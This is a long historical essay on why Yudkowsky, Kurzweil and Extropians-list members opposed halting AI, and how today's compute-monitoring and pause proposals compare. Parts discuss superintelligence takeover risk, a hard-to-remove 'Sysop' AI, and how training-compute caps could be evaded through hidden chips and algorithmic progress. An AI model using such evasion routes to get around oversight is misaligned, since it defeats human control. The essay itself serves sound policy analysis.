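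But a permanent halt would probably be less bad than extinction. People could go on living good lives, and if value has a limit, those lives might be worth a considerable share of the best possible future. A halt only on superintelligence would give up much less than Joy's full proposal, and might still leave ways to settle space.

It is also hard to see how a ban could last for millions of years. Opponents of a halt often say that governments could not maintain one for even a few decades. They can consistently worry that a ban might either collapse early or become permanent, but the more confident they are that it would collapse, the less they should fear that it would be permanent. MacAskill and Assadi regard AGI itself as a likely cause of a lasting concentration of power, so going ahead with AGI has a similar danger.

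Supporters of a large future may be willing to wait for it. *For A Deep Reflection* describes Ord's proposal for a "Long Reflection", in which humanity would spend a long time deciding what to do with the cosmos before settling it. Ord would begin this only once humanity was safe, so he is not proposing to halt AI. But his proposal shows that a long wait need not much trouble someone with impersonal values.

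Even a much shorter halt would outlast the people now alive. Bostrom noted in 2002 that if a good future has to include most of them, even a smooth transition to posthuman life eighty years later would count as an existential disaster, unless life extension or cryonics had preserved them until then.

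## Friendly AI as a route to utopia

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence within about ten years, and he did not expect anyone to wait eighty years for a posthuman life. The Singularity Institute's original aim of creating a Friendly, self-improving AI came out of that plan. He hoped the AI would end death and poverty and protect humanity from other new technologies. If he was right about the protection, a halt to AI could lead to human extinction as well as prevent utopia.

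### The fastest route to the singularity

On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, announced in *Sites* an essay called "Staring into the Singularity", which he thought would interest every human on Earth. He wanted to convince readers that they could not comprehend beings smarter than themselves and that discussing life after the singularity was futile. He also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

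Yudkowsky wanted to hurry towards superintelligence, even though nobody could comprehend it, because he assumed it would be good. He reasoned that if anything truly had moral value, a superintelligence would discover what it was, and if nothing did, there was nothing to lose. But a mind might have no reason to care that people want to stay alive, even if it understood this perfectly well.

Three years later, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed in *The Plan to Singularity* to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, then use its added intelligence to do so again. Volunteers would write the core software, companies would use it to make programming cheaper, and a nonprofit "Singularity Institute" would pay for the final project. He wanted to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005.

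Yudkowsky's deadline for friendly AI was the arrival of nanotechnology, which he thought would soon lead to a nuclear war, or to a war with nanoweapons that might kill everyone. He estimated when nanotechnology, AI and uploading (the transfer of human minds to computers) would each arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2010, and expected AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. But he thought money and programmers could speed up AI much more easily than uploading, so AI had the best chance of arriving before nanotechnology.

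He wrote that humanity could not afford to be "picky, at all" about what kind of singularity it got. In case nanotechnology came first, he suggested survival stations in space, and he ranked the survival of individuals, including himself, below the survival of the species. For someone with those priorities, a delay of a few years hardly matters unless it adds to the danger, so fear of nanotechnology can explain his hurry in 1999 better than a wish to live forever. He had been thinking about nanotechnology since he was eleven, but it's less clear that this fear explains the 1996 slogan, which presented speed as the meaning of life rather than as a way to escape a disaster.

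In the same document, Yudkowsky told supporters not to offer people who distrusted technology "a big carrot, like eternal life or infinite wealth", because they would find these unnatural. Supporters should appeal to altruism and courage, but only to emotions they felt themselves. He also wanted readers to learn about the exciting parts of the singularity before the frightening ones, because people already attached to the idea of "Apotheosis", a godlike future, might find it easier to accept the necessary risks. He thought it would be unethical to use that attachment to persuade them that there were no risks.

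This is close to the hypothesis that hope made people more inclined to believe a halt was impossible or unwise. Yudkowsky regarded the effect as legitimate, since a large benefit can justify a risk. But people attached to the benefit can also estimate the risk less carefully, and he had become attached to it long before he studied the danger. He was also prepared to fight or evade regulation of AI, if necessary by moving the work to Australia or China.

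### Benevolence as a design problem

Around the time he founded the institute, which opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky gave up the assumption that a superintelligence would automatically be good. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he recalled making a "huge philosophical blunder" about morality at sixteen and not acknowledging the problem until he was twenty. He was born in September 1979, so he made the blunder in 1995 or 1996 and acknowledged the problem between September 1999 and September 2000.

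On 15 June 2001, Yudkowsky published his first attempt at a solution, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He rejected fixed commands such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because an AI that wanted to do something else would eventually find a way around them. He argued that the programmers had to create an AI that wanted to be benevolent and would use its growing intelligence to correct their mistakes. He compared it to Gandhi, who was free to become evil but chose not to because it would have hurt people.

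Yudkowsky thought Friendly AI was achievable partly because selfishness and the abuse of power are products of human evolution, which an AI would not inherit. That is a reason not to fear a resentful robot, but an AI can be dangerous without being selfish. By 2004 he was warning that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

In 2001 he was fairly optimistic. He admitted that nothing was perfectly safe, but hoped to win without ever coming close to losing. He predicted that making an AI Friendly would take programmers less than a tenth as much work as creating the rest of it. If that had been true, careful developers would have fallen only slightly behind careless ones, and there would have been much less reason to halt AI development.

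### What Friendly AI was for

In his short summary of what a Friendly AI should achieve, Yudkowsky listed "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The word "involuntary" was important. He suspected that death might be wrong only because people don't want to die, and he thought nobody should interfere with anyone's choice of life or death. For those who chose life, he imagined endless growth in mind and character, "life without bound, without end".

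The AI would begin as a "Transition Guide", which would develop nanotechnology safely and help humanity through the singularity. In what Yudkowsky called the Sysop Scenario, it would then become, or create, a superintelligence that managed all the matter in human space much as an operating system manages a computer. Killing, hurting or altering someone without permission would become as impossible as breaking a law of physics, but people could otherwise do as they liked. Regardless of wealth, each of the six billion people then alive might receive an equal share of the solar system and choose whether to upload or stay on Earth.

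He had two reasons for preferring one system to a collection of independent societies, each with its own superintelligence. If attack was easier than defence, sooner or later one superintelligence would attack and take over everyone it could reach. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If defence was easier, nobody could rescue the members of a society that tortured them.

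Both arguments are reasonable if the Sysop is trustworthy. A Sysop with a slightly wrong idea of harm would be at least as hard to remove as the aggressor. People who wanted no superintelligence could refuse to upload, but they would still have to live under the Sysop, because Yudkowsky expected it to keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth.

He did not want programmers to build in the Sysop Scenario as a goal, because he still thought nobody could foresee what lay beyond the singularity. He expected a benevolent AI to choose that scenario, but said it should choose something else if that would be better for people. He described the project as creating "a messenger to send on ahead to find humanity's destiny", which had to handle any philosophical crisis at least as well and as altruistically as a human would.

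Yudkowsky added that humanity would face the unknown whether the first superhuman mind arrived tomorrow or in a million years. This is true, but it's a weak argument against waiting, because people who had studied the problem longer might build a better mind.

Yudkowsky also considered whether people would enjoy the result. His online essay *Singularity Fun Theory* asks whether fun requires danger, and whether people who live forever would have to alter themselves to avoid boredom, perhaps so that they could happily spend a thousand years carving table legs. He hoped to show that they would not have to. His utopia therefore offered more than an escape from aging, and anyone who shared his hope for it had more to lose from an open-ended halt than extra years of ordinary life.

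### An AI that does no harm and an AI that does good

Yudkowsky's idea of Friendliness combined a duty not to hurt people with a duty to help them. An AI could satisfy the first duty by doing nothing. He noted that a being with absolute power that refused to use it would be "effectively nonexistent to us". Under such an AI, people would go on aging and could still destroy themselves with nanotechnology.

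A halt also ensures that AI does no harm, so someone who wanted only a harmless AI could accept one quite easily, while someone who needed AI to end death or protect the world could not. The more ambitious aim is also harder to achieve, because the programmers have to decide what a good world is or find a way for the AI to work it out.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* was Yudkowsky's attempt to do this without imposing his own values. He began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would obey him without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known more. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would want if he knew more.

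He proposed that the first superintelligence should work out humanity's collective volition, meaning what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if we had "grown up farther together". The AI would act where these improved wishes agreed. It would weigh them by how strongly and consistently people held them, so a firm preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. It would need much less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about.

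People's improved wishes could then replace the whole arrangement with a different one. Yudkowsky wanted this option because the programmers might be wrong about morality, and he thought later generations might find some of our ordinary practices as horrifying as we find slavery. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. He called the theory unfinished and said it had become partly obsolete within two days of his writing it.

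The proposal treats people much more fairly than a utopia designed by programmers would, but it takes their wishes into account only after somebody has built a superintelligence. The system would shut itself down if humanity's improved wish was to have no such AI, but by then everyone would have borne the risk that it did not work as intended. A person who wanted a halt would object to that risk, and the procedure includes no way to consult them beforehand.

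Yudkowsky said in the same essay that he valued the six billion people then alive and the trillions or more who might live later. He personally wanted protection from aging, among other things, but he put survival first. He wrote that deciding on something nice for the AI to do was easier than designing a self-improving AI that would not automatically wipe out the human species. He compared debating utopia before solving that problem to planning the victory party before winning the revolution.

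The institute's stated purpose eventually changed in the same direction. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. A halt might serve that purpose, but an open-ended halt would have defeated the original one.

### Why a halt seemed to lose both utopia and protection

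In 2001 Yudkowsky still thought that building Friendly AI quickly was safer than waiting. His case, apart from his doubt that anyone could enforce relinquishment, comes to four claims:

1. Without a superintelligence, nanotechnology or another new technology is likely to destroy humanity.
2. Careful people can build a Friendly AI before this happens.
3. A Friendly AI would prevent such disasters and then help to create a good world.
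4. A halt to AI would not stop the other technologies.

If all four are true, people who halt AI lose both utopia and protection. He thought AI should come before nanotechnology, because safe AI would do more to reduce the danger from nanotechnology than safe nanotechnology would do to reduce the danger from AI. For example, an AI that worked as a researcher could develop defences against nanoweapons and refuse to develop the weapons.

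Yudkowsky also warned against running from one danger into a larger one. He imagined people who face a 20 percent risk of extinction and prefer a plan with a 5 percent chance of eliminating the risk and a 95 percent chance of raising it to 90 percent. The plan appeals to them because it might remove the danger completely, but its total risk of extinction is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 percent.

The same kind of calculation shows how much his case depended on the first claim. Suppose going ahead with AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and a halt would eventually lower this to 15 percent. If other technologies have a chance n of destroying humanity during the halt, the total risk of halting is n + (1 − n) × 15 percent.

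| Chance that other technologies destroy humanity during the halt | Total risk with a halt | Total risk without one |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 74.5 percent | 20 percent |
| 10 percent | 23.5 percent | 20 percent |
| 1 percent | about 16 percent | 20 percent |

The halt reduces the total risk only if n is below about 6 percent. If n is 70 percent, the halt would be a terrible mistake even if everyone obeyed it. Someone who thought a halt to AI was feasible and had no interest in a posthuman life could therefore still reject it because they wanted AI for protection.

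This reasoning works much better against a halt to AI alone than against Joy's proposal. Joy also wanted to give up nanotechnology and dangerous genetic engineering, and if he had succeeded, n would have fallen sharply. To argue against Joy from the need for protection, Yudkowsky also had to believe that people would not give up nanotechnology, so his argument depended on feasibility after all.

Another reason he gave for haste was that more powerful computers reduce the skill needed to build an AI but do not make it any easier to build a Friendly one. Each year, more people would be able to create a dangerous AI, so he concluded that delaying research on Friendly AI would not make the problem easier.

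That seems right about safety research, but people could continue to work on the theory of Friendliness during a halt to building self-improving AI. Whether this would lower the risk depends on how fast the theory advances and whether hardware continues to improve. Yudkowsky himself proposed a sensible test, comparing the safety gained by waiting for a better AI with the risk of disaster from other technologies in the meantime. At the lowest level of danger in the table, his test would favour waiting.

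### How the forecasts turned out

According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky predicted in 1999 that a nanotechnological catastrophe would occur between 2003 and 2015, and put the chance of human extinction from nanotechnology at more than 70 percent. "Grey goo" means self-copying machines that consume everything on Earth. Yudkowsky wrote that without some kind of transhuman intelligence "real soon", humanity was "dead meat".

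No such catastrophe happened. Human survival is only limited evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast, since nobody would be here to discuss it if the worst had happened. But the technology did not arrive on his schedule either. There were no nanoweapons for a Friendly AI to protect us from in 2015, so halting AI from 2000 until then would have lost none of the protection he feared losing.

He was also too optimistic about his own project. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, records that in 2001 he expected the final stage of a seed AI between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. No AI had improved itself into a superintelligence by 2020. His estimate of 2020 for AI without any special effort looks better, because AI has since advanced very quickly while the nanotechnology he feared has not appeared. He seems to have been most wrong about which technology would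 come first, and his argument for hurrying depended on that prediction.

Yudkowsky thought that a mind would require an enormous amount of brilliant programming, and he dismissed the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. Modern neural networks, which depend on very powerful computers, are much closer to the idea he dismissed. This supports his warning that better hardware would make AI easier to build, but not his prediction that Friendliness would be a small part of the work, because current methods for making AI systems safe are still unreliable.

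Someone in 1999 could not fairly be blamed for not knowing all this. Drexler had been quoted as expecting nanotechnology in 2015, and Joy feared it too. But Yudkowsky was asking humanity to accept the danger of AI based on a forecast about another technology that did not yet exist. A smaller and more uncertain estimate of the risk from nanotechnology would have left much more room to delay AI. His failed forecast does not show that superintelligence is useless as protection. Someone who expects engineered diseases to be very dangerous could make the same argument today, but would need to show that the danger is large enough and that AI would reduce it.

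### The realisation of late 2002

Yudkowsky changed his mind again after recognising that benevolence was a problem. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dates this change to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done.

Until then, he wrote, he had not emotionally believed that he could fail. He had accepted that nanotechnology might kill everyone, but he thought that if humanity survived, the singularity would follow and would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even when he began working on Friendly AI, he felt like a teenager who knows about car accidents but does not wear a seat belt. He attributed this to having been "raised in technophilia" and to valuing the future more than his own life.

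He also described his earlier arguments for continuing "at full speed, just as I had planned to do before". The plan came first, and his reasons for it changed over time. In 1996 he wanted speed for its own sake, in 1999 he wanted to outrun nanotechnology, and in 2001 he thought a Friendly AI was the safest way to do so. One would expect this pattern from a rationalisation. His reasons may also have improved and happened to support the same conclusion, and he did eventually abandon that conclusion.

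*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* is some of the best evidence that enthusiasm for the future distorted Eliezer Yudkowsky's judgement, but he did not consider that enthusiasm the main cause. He suspected that his earlier self had been reluctant to slow progress towards a singularity that seemed "so right and so necessary". But he thought he had mostly been unwilling to admit that he was not ready to write code. AI researchers respected people who had a program, or at least a plan to write one once they had funding, and he shared that attitude. Professional pride is a different motive from a desire for immortality. He was also describing his younger self from memory.

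Yudkowsky concluded that he should have refused to proceed until he knew it was safe. He stopped trying to build an AI and concentrated on safety theory, giving up speed but not his hopes. He did not ask everyone else to stop, though he does now. On 9 December 2002 he said he would like to see organisations work on increasing human intelligence, which might have been a slower route to the same future. But he thought they would need at least $100 million a year, and that humanity was not attentive enough to support them while computers kept improving.

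Yudkowsky also reconsidered the fear that a careful project would lose to a careless one. He had used this argument himself, but now suspected that developers who repeated it could easily imagine losing to a rival and could not really imagine killing everyone by their own mistake. Shane Legg, the future cofounder of DeepMind, commented under the 2008 essay that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving it beforehand was unlikely to be first. Yudkowsky answered that researchers could not see what the problem required until they put rivals and time pressure out of their minds. This is good advice for avoiding a catastrophe of one's own making, but it did nothing to stop Legg or anyone else from building an AI first.

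## The argument that a halt could not work

The fear that someone less careful would build AI first was also central to Yudkowsky's case against Joy, which he made in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. He marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and gave a plus to "selective support", which means speeding up the technology one prefers. His case against relinquishment would make sense to someone with no interest in a posthuman life.

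### The case in 2001

Yudkowsky thought a ban on human cloning might partly succeed by keeping cloning rare, secretive and expensive, but a ban on AI would have to prevent anyone from developing it even once. Joy had written that "we" must relinquish the technology, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to decide that. If it were, it could more easily end world hunger. He thought that, at most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI.

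Meanwhile computers would keep improving. AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, then of "a lone hacker in a basement", and finally it might emerge by accident. He wrote that anyone who claimed they could stop the growth of computing power should first persuade the world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

He also expected a failed ban to do harm. It would take AI projects out of public view, stop academics from spreading ideas about Friendliness, and give the lead to countries or factions that cared less about safety. It would slow AI research more than it slowed hardware, so whoever finally broke the ban would have more powerful computers and need less understanding to succeed. He thought even an unsuccessful campaign for a ban would do harm by spreading the idea that AI was evil.

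A ban achieves little until enough governments join. Selective support doesn't require such agreement, so a few dozen people who favour Friendly AI can start working on it immediately. This is an advantage, but people who support the wrong technology can also do harm without first gaining political power.

He objected to regulation for a different reason. He expected legislators to demand unbreakable rules like Asimov's laws, which he considered useless. An inspector could check whether a nanomachine encrypted its own blueprint, but no court could verify that an AI's programmers had not fooled themselves. He preferred informal pressure from researchers who understood the problem. This is a good argument against writing a recipe for safe AI into law. It is much weaker against a halt, because inspectors would only need to check whether someone was building the AI, not whether it was Friendly.

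### Kurzweil's reply to Joy

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, had answered Joy eight months earlier. He shared Joy's concerns and often defended them against people who thought such technologies impossible. But he called it untenable to abandon a whole field such as nanotechnology. In his view, nanotechnology was the result of a general trend toward smaller machines, and many projects were contributing to it for different reasons, so there was no central programme to cancel. If responsible people gave it up, he argued, the work would continue underground and terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise. He made the same argument to computer scientists in *Communications of the ACM*.

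Kurzweil combined the argument that a halt could not work with an appeal to values. He asked whether anyone should tell millions of people with cancer that society was cancelling all bioengineered treatments, and he called relinquishment "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. The economic point supports both arguments, since lost income is a reason not to want a ban and a reason to expect others to break it.

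Kurzweil's alternative was the "fine-grained" relinquishment that Max More also accepted. Engineers would agree not to build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. They might also use a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which each machine has to get its copying instructions from a secure central server. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance.

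None of these rules deals with AI, although Kurzweil listed intelligent robots among the dangers. A simple nanomachine that lacks its instructions will stop, but a superintelligence might find a way to obtain them. Kurzweil took some comfort from the history of computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers and networks. But defenders had learned from thousands of viruses, and they might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

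### Whether the premises depend on transhumanist values

People could expect AI to become easier to build without wanting a posthuman life. Joy accepted the premise about computing power, and that was why he feared intelligent robots.

Doubts about a global "we" also have no special connection with transhumanism, although they probably came easily to the libertarians on the Extropians list. Molloy (2001), in *Fukuyama on Bill Joy's relinquishment*, quoted an interview in which the political scientist Francis Fukuyama said it was "extremely difficult to renounce science". Fukuyama, who later called transhumanism one of the world's most dangerous ideas, had no hopes of immortality to protect, so his doubts about relinquishment at the time are good evidence here. But "extremely difficult" is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's "implausible to the point of impossibility".

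Others rejected Joy's alarm but did not think the technology was unstoppable. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, argued that the future can seem unavoidable because people who predict technology pay so little attention to its social context. The futurist Jamais Cascio, in IEET's *Open the Future*, denied that technological development was a law of the universe, but still thought that direct attempts to prevent a singularity would drive the work to secretive agencies and corporations.

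The claim that a failed ban would favour careless developers depends more on hope, because it assumes that careful developers could succeed. Suppose careful developers had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and careless ones had a 60 percent chance. A ban that gave careless developers the lead would then triple the risk. But if nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safe, and the risk were 60 percent for everyone, it would not matter who led, and even a ban that some developers evaded would gain time. Yudkowsky's prediction that Friendliness would add little to the work was a technical judgement, but it was also what someone who longed for a Friendly AI would want to believe.

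In the policy chapter, he never counted the people who would die because of a delay. In the document's list of common questions, he again discussed waiting only in terms of risk. This supports the view that his doubts about a halt were enough for him to reject it. However, he had advised supporters in 1999 not to offer eternal life to people who distrusted technology, so he may have left out these deaths for tactical reasons. He had described his hopes for endless life only a few pages earlier.

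Yudkowsky attributed his opponents' position to their psychology. He wrote that when people flinch from a frightening technology, it "becomes necessary for them to believe that the technology can be stopped entirely", and that they feel a need to do something, even if it makes matters worse. This may be true of some people, but someone who longs for a technology may equally need to believe that nobody can stop it, and Yudkowsky did not apply the idea to his own side. James Hughes, a director of the World Transhumanist Association, was more even-handed. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008) quotes his suggestion that both utopian and apocalyptic thinking about technology can lead people to misjudge catastrophic risks or become fatalistic.

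### Options left out of the 2001 case

Yudkowsky dismissed control of hardware in one sentence, as a "planetwide shift away from computing technology". A much narrower policy would have covered only the largest computers, or the few factories that could make the most advanced chips. He mentioned IBM's public plan to build one of the largest machines by 2005, so he knew such machines were conspicuous. But he did not estimate what inspecting them would cost, how many countries would have to agree, or how long an agreement might last.

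He had some reason to overlook this. He expected AI to depend mostly on brilliant design, and if a clever enough programmer could build an AI on ordinary computers, inspecting the largest computers would achieve little. But in the same chapter he wrote that nobody knew how much computing power an AI would need, which should have made him less sure that control was impossible.

Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, pointed out that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention. This badly weakens Joy's main precedent and is probably the best historical evidence that a ban can leave dangerous work to the people who cheat. Hughes also noted that the United States and Russia had refused any-time, any-place inspections, and that governments had never managed to completely ban a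 technology that also had beneficial uses.

Hughes still wanted international agencies with surveillance powers, backed by sanctions and if necessary by military force. Agencies that strong could also enforce a halt, so his objection to a ban was partly that people would not give up the benefits, including, in his view, billions of lives that anti-aging research might save this century. He admitted that his own plan might sound as quixotic as relinquishment. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard also argued for regulating AI, so people in these circles could have known of the idea.

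A temporary slowdown received even less attention. Yudkowsky wrote that relinquishing development makes sense only if getting the technology a few years later is worth having a "noncompliant state or faction" develop it first. But a pause lets someone else get there first only if it lasts longer than the lead of those who pause. If careful developers are two years ahead, they can stop for a year and still be first.

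He understood this about a single project. He proposed a "controlled ascent", in which an AI improving too quickly would stop and call its programmers so they could catch up. He wanted this to take little time compared with the gaps between competing projects. The same reasoning could have supported a short pause by the leading countries, but he did not discuss one.

### Chips and data centres

Companies, not lone hackers, have built the frontier AI models, training them in large data centres on specialised chips that very few factories can make. Hughes thought the idea of a "facility" was "completely irrelevant" to AI research, but he was wrong about frontier training. Inspectors can look for the buildings, power lines and shipments of chips it needs.

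People have now worked out what such inspections might involve. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which cap the number of computer operations used to train a model, one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also monitor training above 10²² operations, which sixteen H100s, a type of data-centre chip, can perform in about a week. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 190 years, so somebody with sixteen hidden chips could not train one of today's frontier models by current methods.

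There is also something closer to a "we" than there was in 2001, because a few companies can negotiate in a way that all of humanity cannot. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own figures and discussing the measure's drawbacks. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its chief executive has called for coordinated pacing and that it plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems. But these are proposals to slow down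 under certain conditions, and a voluntary agreement would not bind a competitor that stayed out.

### Algorithmic progress

Yudkowsky's warning that AI would come within reach of smaller groups may still prove right, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Kaplan reported that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure is well below the strict limit in two of the four proposals, although both would regulate training above 10²⁵.

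backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's figure covered most of the models and not necessarily the largest. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't remove the problem, since the models below the limit included some that advanced the frontier.

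How soon the problem becomes serious depends on the rate of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggested a rate ten times as high, but a commenter objected that the result was due to a few unusually inefficient models. The table shows how long it would take, at a constant rate of progress, before a much smaller training run could match a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

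| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10²⁴ operations are enough | Time until 10²² operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

At the sixfold rate, in about five years sixteen chips could do in a week what takes a data centre today. The trend might not continue that far, because some improvements may work only at large scale. A halt would also slow the trend, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The draft treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, but this is much harder to police than a data centre, since a few people can do some of it with modest equipment. *Creating Friendly AI* contains nothing on how to police such research, while *Verifying Restrictions on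 Frontier AI Research* (2026) is entirely about it.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) built a mathematical model of a pause between two rival countries. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. As computing power grows, a country that cheats can reach the level of AI capability frozen by the pause sooner, so the other has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation is possible for 18.9 months. The leader also keeps its advantage longer than one might expect, because a follower learns partly by copying and has less to copy as it catches up.

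Gan's result supports Yudkowsky's argument against a permanent ban much more than it supports an argument against a pause of a year or so. It also suggests that a halt becomes more workable as more governments come to fear AI, because a country that thinks AI more dangerous gains more from an agreement and can accept more expensive monitoring. Yet in 2001 Yudkowsky, who feared AI more than almost anyone, was telling people that even advocating relinquishment would do harm.

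## What the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists show about motives

Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* for the public, and Max More wrote his essay as a rebuttal. On the mailing lists, both men had to answer people who shared their hopes and remembered their earlier statements. Some asked what the others would do if waiting made a good outcome more likely, and a few wanted to wait.

### The daily deaths, 1998

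In 1998 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, posed a hypothetical to Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. Bostrom felt fairly sure that it would be right to postpone the singularity by a year if doing so would dramatically raise the chance that everyone alive survived it. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant that people should push harder, given that 150,000 people die every day. Bostrom said the deaths were a consideration, but he wanted to weigh them against all the minds that had ever died or might one day live.

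Yudkowsky himself was in a hurry because a longer wait gave humanity more time to destroy itself, not because of the deaths. He said he had no moral preference about when the singularity came, as long as it came in the next thousand years or so, and he suspected that urgency was a human perversion. He would have liked his grandparents to live to see it, but he treated that as a personal wish. By his own account, then, D, the harm from delay itself, was close to zero.

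Bostrom's hypothetical was about people's survival, but Yudkowsky replied that his answer would depend on how waiting affected the chance of a singularity. Someone with that priority might refuse a delay that would save everyone alive but make a singularity slightly less likely. So his values alone could have led him to reject some halts, though not because he wanted to escape death.

Bostrom doubted that a superintelligence would automatically be moral, and thought a year or two might be well spent on adjusting its goals. Yudkowsky thought delay was far more likely to make things worse. Five years before *Astronomical Waste*, both men already cared more about the odds of success than about speed, but they disagreed about whether delay would improve those odds.

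### A poster who wanted to go first, March 1999

On 25 March 1999 a member who signed as den Otter replied to the post in which Yudkowsky had called humanity "dead meat". Den Otter thought Yudkowsky exaggerated the danger from war and nanotechnology and underestimated the danger from superintelligences. He regarded any superintelligence other than himself as an unacceptable threat, whether it had started as a program or a human, because he would be completely at its mercy. He wanted to delay the singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself".

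Den Otter is a clear counterexample to the idea that a longing for immortality made people oppose delay. He wanted a delay because he wanted to live indefinitely, and he said he would ignore any objective morality that required him to die. A person who expects to lose everything if somebody else gets there first has a very high r0, the risk of going ahead, so almost any delay looks worthwhile to him as long as he doesn't die of old age in the meantime.

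However, he did not explain how anyone could impose a delay. His practical plan was to escape into space, perhaps to Mars, in a vehicle that could support its passengers for at least ten years, while research on uploading continued at full speed. His aim was quite different from Joy's, because he wanted to reach his own singularity sooner while delaying other people's.

### The first reactions to Joy, March 2000

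Joy's essay appeared in the April issue of *Wired*, which was on sale by the middle of March. On 13 March M. E. Smith, a member of the Extropians list, was surprised to find no reaction to it there. Smith predicted that many members would disagree with Joy's view that people could and should prevent the end of humanity.

An unnamed member, who had not yet read the essay, replied that it depended on what "humanity" meant. Extropians would not accept grey goo or a biotechnological accident that killed everyone, but they could accept people becoming nonbiological. Some, like Moravec, would accept machines replacing humans altogether, and the writer said the urge to fight such "mind children" sounded like "mindless genetic programming". This argument is entirely about values, so if the writer believed it, a workable ban on AI would have been no more attractive than an unworkable one.

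Another member, John, called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and found it a little sad to see that attitude in the heart of Silicon Valley. On 14 March, More quoted this and said he had not read the essay yet. He belonged to a private email list run by *Wired*, whose members included Joy. The journalist Charles Platt was already criticising the magazine there for publishing the essay. More offered to pass on questions and wrote his own reply in May.

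Ken Clements found the essay well written and expected it to be a watershed, because the public would learn from it that the technology was real. But he thought that nobody controlled technological progress, and that self-organising AI would get going somewhere whether or not anyone set out to build it. In the same message he said that species naturally come and go, and that humans would have to modify themselves to have a future among the stars. It's impossible to tell from this whether he welcomed the change because he thought it was inevitable, or the other way round.

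These messages were all sent within two days of each other. They show that at least one member disliked Joy's attitude immediately, and that another had a defence of machine successors ready before reading Joy.

### Leitl's dissent, autumn 2000

Eugene Leitl was the most persistent dissenter. He wrote from a university address in Munich and hoped that people would eventually survive by uploading their minds. In late September 2000 he said he would use nuclear weapons against individual laboratories if they posed a convincing threat to the world.

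In *Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked whether Leitl was so sure that he understood the danger better than the people who had built the AI. He wrote that one group would create one mind, which would create the singularity. He thought this followed from the nature of technology and intelligence and was "not a policy decision", so the best course was to trust the engineers. He denied saying this only because he expected to be one of them. Within an hour he posted a correction saying that coercion would only make the situation worse, and added, "We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope".

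That remark introduces a principled objection to coercion, a motive separate from hopes for posthuman life and judgements about feasibility. Someone with this objection may reject a ban even if it would work. Den Otter had appealed to the same politics for the opposite purpose, arguing that every libertarian should prefer no singularity to life under posthuman gods.

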